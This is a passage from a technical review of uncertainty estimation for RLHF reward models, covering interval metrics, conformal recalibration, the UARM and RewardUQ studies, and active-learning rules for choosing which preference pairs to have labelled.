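| Intervals | Confident true | Unconfident true | Confident false | Unconfident false | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Wide | 30 | 40 | 5 | 25 | 0.28 |
| Narrow | 56 | 14 | 18 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Zero width | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.24 |

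The wide intervals score 0.30/0.76 − 0.05/0.44 = 0.28. The narrow intervals score higher, even though confident errors rise from 5 to 18, and from 14% to 24% of all confident predictions. Ranking them higher may suit someone choosing training examples, but not someone who wants to avoid harmful mistakes. A model with no uncertainty estimate scores 0.24, and would score 0.62 if its accuracy were 90%, so differences in ranking score partly reflect accuracy.

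The confident-false rate also counts label noise as error. If every pair has a reward gap of exactly 1 and a model has learned this, its intervals should be extremely narrow, yet 27% of single votes will contradict its predictions and count as confident false. Wider intervals would lower the confident-false rate but describe the reward less accurately.

*RewardUQ* also extends calibration error to the bounds. It groups pairs into bins $B_m$ by their upper bound on the preference probability and computes

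$$\mathrm{EBCE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\max\big(f_m-\bar p_m,\,0\big),$$

where $f_m$ is the observed frequency in the bin and $\bar p_m$ the average upper bound. For example, take a bin with 200 of 1,000 predictions and an average upper bound of 60%. If people chose the first response 66% of the time, the bin adds 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 to the error. If they chose it 50% of the time, the bin adds nothing.

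The calculation includes every pair in both orders. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so without the reversed copies the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin. Reversing a pair also turns its lower bound into an upper bound, so one number covers both bounds.

Very wide bounds can have a bound calibration error of zero, because no observed frequency can exceed an upper bound of 100%. Bounds of zero width can also have zero error if the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. In the earlier example with gaps of 2 and −2, bounds of 45% and 55% around every prediction would have an error of about zero but contain none of the true probabilities. The metric detects bounds that are wrong on average within a bin, but it does not measure coverage.

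Requiring that the two responses' intervals not overlap is stricter than requiring that the interval for the gap between them exclude zero, as the example with detail and formality showed. Even when the two errors are independent and equal in size, the gap must be 1.41 times as large to pass the first test as to pass the second. Methods differ in how much error they treat as shared by both responses, so the choice of test may affect how they rank.

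### What the RewardUQ comparison found

The study compares four methods: an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 samples in a model trained by DPO, and the Bayesian linear head. The starting models are general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are versions of Qwen 3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit computation, the study tests the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

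The study trains each method on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (about 273,000). It uses about 1,000 UltraFeedback validation pairs to choose settings, keeping those with an ECE below 0.05 and a bound calibration error below 0.01, then taking the one with the highest ranking score. The final test is RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

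The Bayesian linear head has the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads scores higher when both train on UltraFeedback. The starting model has a larger effect than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen improve considerably when it is already a reward model. When it is a general-purpose model, they score lower than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt its features. The reward-tuned models have both higher accuracy and higher confident-true rates, so the gain can't be attributed to interval quality alone.

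Larger models bring diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence. As models grow, the confident-false rate falls more slowly than the confident-true rate rises. The *RewardUQ* project page describes calibration as generally good, with ECE below 0.10 and bound calibration error below 0.04 across the tested settings. However, the bound calibration error of the ensemble of small heads rises sharply on the general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

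These results do not establish any method's coverage rate. The study multiplies $u$ by 2 for the small-head ensemble and for dropout, but by 0.5 for the Bayesian head, whose widths come from the unweighted matrix $V$. As the section on fixed features showed, those widths are at most half the ones from the information matrix when the penalty is small. This makes the margin for a response's reward at most a quarter of a standard error, which would contain a normally distributed error about 20% of the time. Such an interval may still rank pairs well. RewardBench gives only one preferred response per pair, so it cannot measure how often an interval contains the true preference probability.

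The study omits policy training so that the reinforcement learning procedure does not obscure differences between uncertainty methods. Its ranking therefore does not show which method best prevents overoptimisation.

### Rescaling predictions and widths

If predictions on held-out choices are too extreme or too cautious, the simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score gap by one number $T$, chosen to maximise the likelihood of those choices. Li and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a judge based on Gemma-2-9B from 0.129 to 0.083. The judge still agreed with the majority 80.7% of the time, because dividing by a positive number does not change which response scores higher.

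Interval widths need a separate correction. With repeated votes, we can divide the measured mean squared error by the mean squared error that the intervals imply, then multiply the widths by the square root of that ratio. In the earlier example the ratio was 0.01/0.0025 = 4, so the widths double. The intervals then match the average size of the error on the tested pairs, but constructing 95% intervals still requires an assumption about the error's distribution, such as normality.

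Conformal recalibration avoids that assumption by using a quantile of the observed errors. It works most simply when people give numerical ratings:

1. Train the model, then set aside $n$ rated responses that neither the reward nor the uncertainty estimate has used.
2. For each one, divide the absolute difference between the rating and the predicted reward by the estimated uncertainty $u$.
3. Sort these ratios. For 90% coverage, take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, and call it $q$.
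4. Give each new response the interval $\hat r \pm q\,u$.

Suppose there are 19 calibration responses and the five largest ratios are 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.5. For 90% coverage, $q$ is the ratio at position $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ in ascending order, which is 2.7, compared with 1.64 for normal errors. A new response with a predicted reward of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.4 then gets an interval of 3.0 ± 1.08. For 95% coverage, $q$ is the ratio at position 19, which is 3.5. With fewer than 19 calibration responses, the position for 95% coverage is past the end of the list, so the interval is infinite.

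If the new response and the 19 calibration responses are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, then the new ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It is among the lowest 18 with probability 90% (slightly more if ties occur), so the interval covers the new rating at this rate even if the reward model is badly wrong.

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets and new responses. For one calibration set of 1,000 responses, the actual coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. It might also differ by topic, such as 98% for everyday questions and 82% for mathematics. Computing a separate $q$ for each topic corrects this when each topic has enough calibration data.

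The same procedure can produce a lower bound. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applies it to process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will reach the right answer. The calibration data record how often the partial solutions succeeded. The method predicts a low quantile of this success rate and shifts it down by an amount computed from held-out errors.

### Why label coverage is not reward coverage

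Intervals that contain 90% of individual ratings may not contain the average rating 90% of the time. If ratings are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 1, then even with a perfect reward model, the interval must be about ±1.64 to contain 90% of them. That is far too wide for the reward, which is the average rating. An interval can also contain most ratings but miss the average. If 95% of people rate a response 5 and 5% rate it 1, an interval from 4.9 to 5.1 contains 95% of the ratings, but the average is 4.8.

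For comparisons, conformal prediction gives a set that can contain the first response, the second, both or neither. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, naming only the likely winner would be right 73% of the time, so 90% coverage for such pairs requires including both responses. The likely winner gets at least 90% of votes only when the gap exceeds 2.2. Barber concludes that predicting noisy binary labels is not a meaningful goal and that we should estimate the probability itself.

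In *Beyond Prediction*, Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) derive coverage for an unobserved quantity by assuming a known model of how that quantity generates the observed outcome. To miss the quantity with probability at most $\alpha$, they first build a conformal set that misses the outcome with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma < \alpha$. They then keep every candidate value of the quantity under which the outcome would fall outside this set with probability at most $\gamma/\alpha$. For the true value, this probability averages at most $\gamma$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$, and the true value is excluded, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time.

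Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply this to the Bradley–Terry model and get a simple formula. If the conformal set contains only the first response, the reward gap is at least

$$\log\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha=0.10$ and $\gamma=0.02$, the gap is at least 1.39 if the set contains only the first response and at most −1.39 if it contains only the second. If the set contains both, every gap remains possible. This will be common because a 98% set can rarely exclude either response when votes are noisy. The method never gives a two-sided interval. A larger $\gamma$ makes single-response sets more common but weakens the bound. Liu, Xu and colleagues use $\alpha=0.30$ and $\gamma=0.20$ in their language-model experiments on rankings. With those values, the formula for pairs would give only a gap of at least −0.69, which does not establish which response is better.

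The guarantee holds on average over pairs and assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that if the true choice probabilities differ from the Bradley–Terry probabilities by $\Delta$ on average, the limit on the miss rate rises to $\alpha(1+\Delta/\gamma)$. In the example, a difference of two percentage points doubles the limit from 10% to 20%.

### Responses from an optimised policy

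Exchangeability fails when we choose responses for their high scores. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. An interval of ±1.64 around each estimate covers the true reward for 90% of them. If we keep only the highest-scoring response, its interval covers the true reward about 44% of the time, because all 16 errors must be below 1.64. With 64 responses, coverage falls to about 4%.

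For best-of-n sampling, we repeat the selection on the calibration prompts. We generate 16 responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and ask people to rate it. These ratings are exchangeable with ratings of responses selected in the same way for new prompts of the same kind. If we change the reward model or the number of samples, we need new ratings.

For a trained policy, we could keep the old calibration responses and weight each one by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting model, both of which we can compute. However, the effective number of calibration responses is at most $n e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model. At 5.7 nats, as in the overoptimisation example in the first section, 1,500 calibration responses have an effective number of at most about five. The practical alternative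 is to collect new labels on the policy's own responses, but these apply only to the version of the policy that produced them.

### UARM

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (June 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues build conformal intervals into the reward model. Their method, UARM, predicts several quantiles of a response's rating and uses the median as the reward. In training, the loss for the 90% quantile penalises predictions below the rating nine times as heavily as predictions above it, which moves the prediction to the 90% point. The penalties for the other quantiles are weighted to match their own levels.

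The quantiles divide the rating scale into $K$ intervals that should each contain a fraction $1/K$ of ratings. For each calibration response, Pan and colleagues find the smallest $m$ for which the narrowest run of $m$ neighbouring intervals contains the actual rating. They then take the conformal quantile of these values. With 999 calibration responses and a 90% target, this is the 900th smallest. If it equals 9 and $K=10$, every new response gets its narrowest run of nine neighbouring intervals, whose total width varies between responses.

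The paper states that exchangeability alone guarantees average coverage. However, the proof also assumes that each longer run contains the shorter ones, which can fail when ratings have two peaks. Suppose four neighbouring intervals have widths 1, 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The shortest single interval is the first, but the shortest pair is the last two, so a rating in the first interval is covered by the run of one but not by the run of two. Growing the run outward from its current position would fix this. The paper also proves the stronger result that coverage holds for each individual response as the data grow, if the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones and ratings have a single peak.

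The training targets are all numerical scores rather than comparisons: helpfulness in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity level in PKU-SafeRLHF. The width of an interval therefore includes label noise, as does the standard deviation in Lou and colleagues' rating model.

Pan and colleagues started from a Llama 3 reward model and held out 20% of each training set for calibration. For each method, they ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty and measured prediction error on the least uncertain half. For the baseline without uncertainty estimates, they used a random half.

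| Dataset | Measure | Random half | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | R² | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| HelpSteer | Mean squared error | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | R² | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| UltraFeedback | Mean squared error | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | R² | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean squared error | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

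R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. UARM has the best result on every measure, by a small margin on the first two datasets and a large one on PKU-SafeRLHF. The methods can differ in their reward predictions as well as their uncertainty estimates, so the table does not show how much of UARM's advantage comes from better ranking by uncertainty and how much from better prediction. The selected responses may also be easier to predict. Judging from the figures, ratings on UltraFeedback had a variance of about 1.9 in UARM's selected half and 3.4 in the random half.

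The comparison sets the target miss rate at 10%, but the paper reports neither the coverage achieved nor the average interval width. It also proposes using interval widths to reduce the influence of uncertain rewards in policy training, but its experiments test only predictions on fixed datasets.

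## Choosing which comparisons to have labelled

Recalibration corrects an interval's width, but only more labels can make the interval narrower without lowering its coverage. Developers can usually generate far more pairs of responses than they can pay people to compare. In active learning, they use the current model to choose which pairs people compare next. The pair with the widest interval is often not the best one to label, although width is a natural guide.

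### How much one comparison adds

The confidence ellipsoid for the reward weights has a volume proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, where $H$ is the information matrix. A new comparison with feature difference $z$ and weight $w = p(1-p)$ adds $w\,zz^\top$ to $H$. If we rescale the weight space so that $H$ becomes the identity matrix, the new term stretches it in one direction only, by a factor of $1 + w\,z^\top H^{-1}z$. The determinant grows by the same factor, so

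$$\log\det(H + w\,zz^\top) - \log\det H = \log\big(1 + w\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big).$$

The formula uses the responses and the current fit but not the labeller's answer, so we can calculate the gain before anyone compares the pair. Half of this gain is the reduction, in nats, in the entropy of the normal approximation to the posterior.

In the earlier example with $H = \mathrm{diag}(25, 1)$ and $w = 0.25$, comparing two responses that differ by one unit of detail gains $\log(1 + 0.25/25)$, or 0.01. Comparing two that differ by one unit of formality gains $\log(1 + 0.25)$, or 0.22, which is 22 times as much. The gain from each further formality comparison is smaller, falling to 0.18, then 0.15 and so on. If we always label the pair with the largest gain, the next 96 comparisons are all on formality, after which both features have a standard error of 0.20. Splitting the 96 comparisons evenly would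 give standard errors of 0.16 for detail and 0.28 for formality.

The gain from labelling a comparison depends on both the feature difference and how uncertain the outcome is. Suppose the fitted weight on formality is 1, so a difference of $t$ units in formality produces a reward gap of $t$.

| Difference in formality | Predicted preference | Weight $w$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
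| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

A vote between two responses with almost the same formality is hard to predict, but it provides little information about the weight on formality. A vote between responses with very different formality also provides little, because almost everyone would choose the same one. Votes are most informative when the gap in predicted reward is about 2.4, where 92% of people would choose the same response, so selecting the pairs with predictions closest to 50% can waste labels. However, this calculation uses the fitted weight. If the true weight were 2 instead of 1, a formality difference of 2.4 units would produce a gap of 4.8 and provide less than half as much information as a difference of one unit. Smaller differences are therefore safer early on, when the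 weights are poorly known.

### The goal determines the pair

Maximising the determinant of $H$ is called D-optimal design. It suits a team that wants accurate rewards everywhere, but other goals may require labelling different pairs. Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses whose estimated rewards have independent errors, with margins of two standard errors.

| Response | Estimated reward |
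|---|---|
| A | 2.0 ± 0.5 |
| B | 1.8 ± 0.6 |
| C | −1.0 ± 2.0 |
| D | −3.0 ± 0.5 |

Common selection rules disagree about which two responses people should compare.

| Rule | What it selects | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Widest gap | The gap with the largest standard error | B and C |
| Log-determinant | The largest $w$ times squared standard error | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best responses under two random draws of the reward function | Almost always A and B |
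| Undecided order | The largest margin minus absolute estimated gap | A and B |
| DeltaUCB | The highest upper bound on the gap | A and D |

Infomax selects the pair of responses whose preference probability varies most between sampled reward models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) raises the objection that this rule can use labels on responses that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. Those labels improve the reward model's estimates of responses that are unlikely to be the best. Thompson sampling avoids this by selecting each response about as often as the sampled reward functions rank it first.

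Optimistic rules use upper bounds instead of random draws to select a response that could still be the best. Either that response turns out to be good, or the comparison shows that its reward was overestimated. DeltaUCB, from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also uses upper bounds, but it selects a pair in which one response could be much better than the other. This is meant to create clear training examples. However, A would beat D more than 99% of the time, so the vote would provide little information about the gap between them.

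### What the guarantees promise

Das and colleagues analyse the widest-gap rule in Active Preference Optimization, or APO. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to all the answers so far and compute $H$.
2. Over all prompts and all pairs of responses, find the pair with the largest $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$.
3. Have a person compare that pair.

After $T$ rounds, APO averages the fitted weights from every round and, for each prompt, selects the response that scores highest under the averaged weights. The theorem bounds the true reward this policy can lose on its worst prompt. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the assumed size of the weights, the bound is of order $d/\sqrt{\kappa T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid. The result assumes that rewards are linear in known, bounded features, that the weights have bounded length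 and sum to zero, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The rule works because the log-determinant can grow only slowly. If feature differences have length at most 1 and $H$ starts as $\lambda I$, the gains from all $T$ comparisons sum to at most $d\log(1 + T/(4d\lambda))$, so the average gain must shrink roughly like $d\log T/T$. Since APO always selects the widest gap and the others are no wider, the uncertainty falls everywhere.

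For a large model, the guarantee gives no useful numerical bound. With 4,096 features, 62,000 comparisons and gaps of up to 4, $d/\sqrt{\kappa T}$ is about 120, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant.

Das and colleagues also prove that selecting prompts at random can fail. In their example, 9,999 of 10,000 prompts have the feature difference (1, 0), and one has (−0.5, 0.87). The true reward gap is 9.2 for every prompt. With 500 random prompts, there is at least a 90% chance that the sample misses the unusual prompt and every label favours the better response. The fitted model then puts all its weight on the first feature and ranks the unusual prompt's responses in the wrong order. The policy loses 9.2 units of reward on that prompt, but only 0.0009 on average over all prompts. The result therefore supports active selection when rare failures matter, such as in safety testing,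 but is little evidence that it improves average quality.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, estimate each response's Borda score, its chance of beating a randomly drawn response to the same prompt. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, keeps upper and lower bounds on these scores and selects the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. It then compares that prompt's response with the highest upper bound against a randomly drawn one. For each prompt, the final policy selects the response that had the highest lower bound in any round.

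The worst-prompt loss of AE-Borda also shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, apart from a factor that depends on how complex the reward function may be and is of order $d\log T$ for a linear kernel. The proof assumes that the reward and the Borda score are both smooth under the same known kernel, and that a large difference in reward produces a large difference in Borda score. Das and colleagues object that a Borda score is generally not linear in the features even when the reward is. They add that a random opponent can waste a label, since almost any sensible answer beats a random one. For language models, Mehta and colleagues draw the opponent from the starting policy or the current one, so it is at least fluent text.

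Both algorithms need answers between rounds. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, consider a team that must send the whole list to labellers at once. Their method, ODPO, finds the share of labels $\pi_b$ for each available feature difference $b$ that minimises

$$\max_b\; b^\top\Big(\sum_{b'}\pi_{b'}\,b'b'^\top\Big)^{-1}b.$$

This is G-optimal design, which minimises the variance of the least certain gap. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows that it has the same solution as D-optimal design, and that the minimum equals $d$. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm computes the shares by repeatedly moving some of the budget to the pair with the largest current value. ODPO then has people compare each pair $\pi_b T$ times, rounded up, and fits the reward model once.

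ODPO leaves out the weights $w$ because there are no answers yet to estimate them from. Leaving them out does little harm under ODPO's assumptions, which limit features and reward weights to length 1. Reward gaps are then at most 2, so $w$ stays between 0.105 and 0.25.

Its expected worst-prompt loss is at most about $30\,d/\sqrt T$ times the square root of a logarithm. Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less than $d\,e^{-5}/(4\sqrt T)$, so the upper bound grows correctly with $d$ and $T$, but its constant is about 18,000 times larger. The upper bound also requires $T \ge d^2$, which is 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. Even with two features, the bound doesn't fall below 2, the largest loss possible under the assumptions, until there are about 49,000 comparisons.

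ODPO also requires all the prompts in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time and may be arbitrarily unusual, no selection rule can bring the loss on the worst prompt to zero. This is because a late prompt can depend on a direction that no earlier comparison could measure.

### Stopping when the order is clear

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that choosing pairs by interval width alone wastes labels. An interval of 3 to 9 for the reward gap between two responses is wide, but we already know which response is better, whereas the narrower interval of −0.2 to 0.4 leaves the order open. Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest value of the interval's half-width minus the absolute estimated gap, which is how much the half-width must shrink for the interval to exclude zero.

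For example, suppose each of 1,000 pairs measures its own feature, and the true gap is 1 for 999 of them and 0.1 for the last. A rule based on width spreads labels almost evenly until it has resolved the hardest pair, so its total is proportional to $1{,}000/0.1^2 = 100{,}000$. The greedy rule stops choosing easy pairs once they are resolved, so its total is proportional to $1{,}000 + 1/0.1^2 = 1{,}100$. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

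The order of two responses matters least when they are almost equally good. Distinguishing a reward gap of 0.01 from zero takes about 100 times as many labels as distinguishing a gap of 0.1, and choosing the worse response loses only 0.01 units of reward. A practical labelling rule would stop requesting labels for a pair once the interval for its reward gap lies within a range that the team considers a tie.

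Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm that orders every pair correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$. In each round, it drops the pairs whose order has become clear and recomputes the best allocation for the rest. Adaptive selection would invalidate the confidence interval used in the proof, so the algorithm finishes by having people compare all the selected pairs again and fits the final model only to the new answers. Anyone who needs a valid interval after active selection can do the same, provided the new answers are independent of the old ones. This doubles the number of labels needed but keeps the benefit of well-chosen pairs.

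### Tests with human labels

Gleave and Irving's ensembles, described earlier, were no better than random selection at choosing comparisons of Reddit summaries. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute this to poor uncertainty estimates and redundant selections within a batch. Their method, BAL-PM, sums two terms for each candidate pair.

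One term is the expected information gain, estimated from an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. It equals the entropy of the average predicted preference minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The subtraction removes the entropy due to label noise, so the gain is almost zero for the earlier pair that split 500 to 500. For the pair of proofs whose gap was equally likely to be +3 or −3, the gain is 0.50 nats, and the maximum is 0.69. When the uncertainty is small, the gain is approximately $\tfrac12 w\,z^\top H^{-1}z$, which matches half the log-determinant gain.

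The other term is larger for prompts that are far from those already selected, as measured by distances between the language model's embeddings. BAL-PM updates this term after every selection within a batch, which takes little compute because it only requires counting nearby prompts. The information gain stays fixed until new labels arrive.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on existing human comparisons of Reddit and news summaries. To predict preferences equally well, it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on the news data. It also outperformed methods that add randomness to the information gain to avoid redundant batches. These are the strongest results with human labels among the studies here, but both datasets concern summarisation. Unlike Gleave and Irving's method, BAL-PM also keeps the language model frozen, so the improvement may not come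 from the diversity term alone.

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. They trained a linear reward model on frozen features from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, selected 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The reward model predicted held-out choices more accurately when their rule selected the training pairs than when the pairs were selected at random or by four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly. Selecting pairs with predictions near 50% gave slow progress at first but almost caught up.

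They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the picks. The greedy rule scored higher than every alternative on average, but its advantage over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a simulation with 100 pairs, selecting pairs with predicted preferences near 50% did much worse than random selection. Forty of the pairs had small reward gaps and gave information about nearly the same direction. The rule kept selecting these pairs, so the labels gave little information about other directions, and many easy pairs still had wide intervals after 20,000 labels.

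### Tests with simulated annotators

Most other experiments use a model in place of human labellers, because active selection needs labels for pairs that no existing dataset contains. Dwaracherla and colleagues simulated the labellers with a reward model built on Gemini Pro and drew each choice from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. The learner was a small network trained on frozen features from the much smaller Gemini Nano. In each round it received 32 prompts, generated 100 responses to each and selected two per prompt for comparison.

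The learned reward model selected the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and progress was measured by how often the simulator preferred that selection to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than random pairs to reach a high win rate. It also beat infomax and a method that favoured high estimated rewards without measuring uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates therefore helped, but only when the rule for choosing pairs suited the goal.

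Das and colleagues report large gains on a simple task, in which a sentiment classifier always labelled the more positive film review as preferred. A reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 pairs that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, on chatbot answers, the policy trained with APO's data won 60% of comparisons against one trained with randomly selected data. They built the training pool for that test to contain more close pairs than the original data, partly to show the value of careful selection, so the advantage may be smaller on an ordinary pool.

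Mehta and colleagues ran eight experiments with three language models, using GPT-4o-mini as the annotator and GPT-4o as the judge. Their method generally outperformed random selection later in training, but they describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run only a few random seeds. They estimated uncertainty from dropout, but the printed formula for the standard deviation does not subtract the mean. Code that follows it as written would measure how improbable the tokens are instead of how much dropout changes their probabilities.

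Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO, which selects pairs by the width of the gradient bound described earlier. In each round, the current policy generated candidate responses, a public reward model labelled the 50 selected pairs, and DPO updated the policy. The same reward model scored the final policy's responses to 100 prompts.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on summarisation and question answering, using Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. Policies trained on the comparisons it selected generally received the highest average rewards, although this lead sometimes disappeared by the last round. They expect selection methods to perform similarly on very noisy data, and observe that the differences between methods also tend to shrink for larger models.

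One competing method, APLP, did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. It selects comparisons partly by the size of the predicted gap. Lin and colleagues suggest that this finds the model's mistakes early on, when many large predicted gaps are wrong, but adds little later, when most are correct. The comparison with APO is less informative because their version of APO did not generate new responses as the policy improved, so it differed from ActiveDPO in more than its selection rule.

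A simulated annotator usually satisfies assumptions that people violate. It has one fixed reward function, never gets tired, and often gives the same answer every time. When the same model also judges the result, a policy can score higher by learning that model's quirks. A more convincing test would use different models as annotator and judge, as Mehta and colleagues did, and then check the main comparison with a few hundred human judgements.

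### Selecting for a large quality gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares nine selection rules on the same prompts. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each wrote a response, and a rule selected two of them. A large language model then scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. An ensemble of small networks supplied the uncertainty estimates for the active rules. To evaluate each rule's dataset, the study separately trained a reward model and a DPO policy on it, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

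The table shows the improvement over the starting model for random selection and the five active rules. The policy score is the average over four benchmarks, and the reward-model score is accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (widest interval for the preference probability) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
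| MaxMinLCB (a strong response and its closest rival) | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS (best response in one random draw, worst in another) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The study treats differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all produced worse policies than random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also produced worse reward models than random selection, and InfoMax did not produce a significantly better one.

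Double Thompson sampling found good responses, but it often paired two strong ones, from which DPO learned little. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired strong responses with much weaker ones. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset.

The success of double Thompson sampling in the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues does not contradict this. Their reward model had to identify the best of 100 responses from a single language model, so it needed to tell strong responses apart. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used the selected pairs as training examples for a new policy, and its candidates came from models of very different quality.

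DeltaUCB's success also does not show that its data give good intervals. RewardBench 2 measures whether a reward model prefers the right response, not whether the estimated reward gap between responses is the right size. As with the best-of-N data discussed earlier, if nearly every label agrees with the prediction, the size of the fitted gap depends mainly on the training penalty. A team that needs both a strong policy and reliable intervals should add comparisons between closer responses.

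### Batches, outliers and cost

Teams usually send pairs to labellers in batches, and taking the highest-scoring pairs without updating $H$ can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Suppose the example has a third feature, humour, and the information is 25 for detail, 1 for formality and 1.5 for humour. Suppose also that the pool has many pairs that differ by one unit in a single feature, each with $w = 0.25$, and we select 50.

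| Method | Formality pairs | Humour pairs | Standard error, formality | Standard error, humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update within the batch | 50 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Update after each selection | 26 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

ActiveDPO updates its matrix after each selection, but the practical version of APO does not, so it needs small batches or a separate check for similar pairs.

Width-based rules also select outliers. A garbled response or one in an unexpected language can have an extreme feature vector and therefore a very wide interval, even if the policy will almost never produce anything like it. One remedy is to reduce the average variance over the pairs that matter, which statisticians call I-optimal design. For a target pair with feature difference $u$, a new comparison reduces the variance of the gap by

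$$\frac{w\,(u^\top H^{-1}z)^2}{1 + w\,z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

With $H = \mathrm{diag}(25, 1)$, one detail comparison reduces the variance for detail by 0.0004, and one formality comparison reduces the variance for formality by 0.2. If only 0.1% of the policy's pairs differ in formality and the rest differ in detail, the detail comparison reduces the average variance twice as much. The formality comparison is the better choice once more than about 0.2% of pairs differ in formality. Averaging over the policy's pairs can give too little weight to rare but serious failures, so a team may want to weight dangerous kinds of response more heavily.

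A rule that selects pairs with predicted preferences near 50% keeps choosing noisy pairs, like the earlier 500–500 split, where more votes add little. Selecting by information gain, as BAL-PM does, avoids this if the ensemble represents its uncertainty well. If it doesn't, limiting the votes per pair or letting labellers mark a pair as impossible to judge protects against the problem.

Scoring the pool can also cost more than the labels it saves. ActiveDPO generates 3,000 responses and computes a gradient for each to select 50 pairs, or 60 responses per label. If selection halves the number of labels needed, it saves one label for each one bought, so it saves money only if processing 60 responses costs less than one label. With the 33% reduction that Melo and colleagues found on Reddit data, the processing would have to cost less than half the price of a label. Expert medical judgements are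 easily expensive enough for selection to save money, but labels from a cheap language model may not be. *ActiveUltraFeedback* generated 30 responses for every prompt, about 1.8 million for 60,000 labels, and acknowledges that its savings are mainly in annotation.

Pairs selected for one model may work poorly for another. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained each on the same three sets of preference comparisons. One set gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. The sets came from clustering rather than active selection, so the test shows only that the value of data depends on the model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, however, pairs selected with one ensemble helped separately trained models, which suggests that pairs chosen for a large difference in quality between responses transfer better than pairs chosen to fill gaps in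 one model's knowledge.

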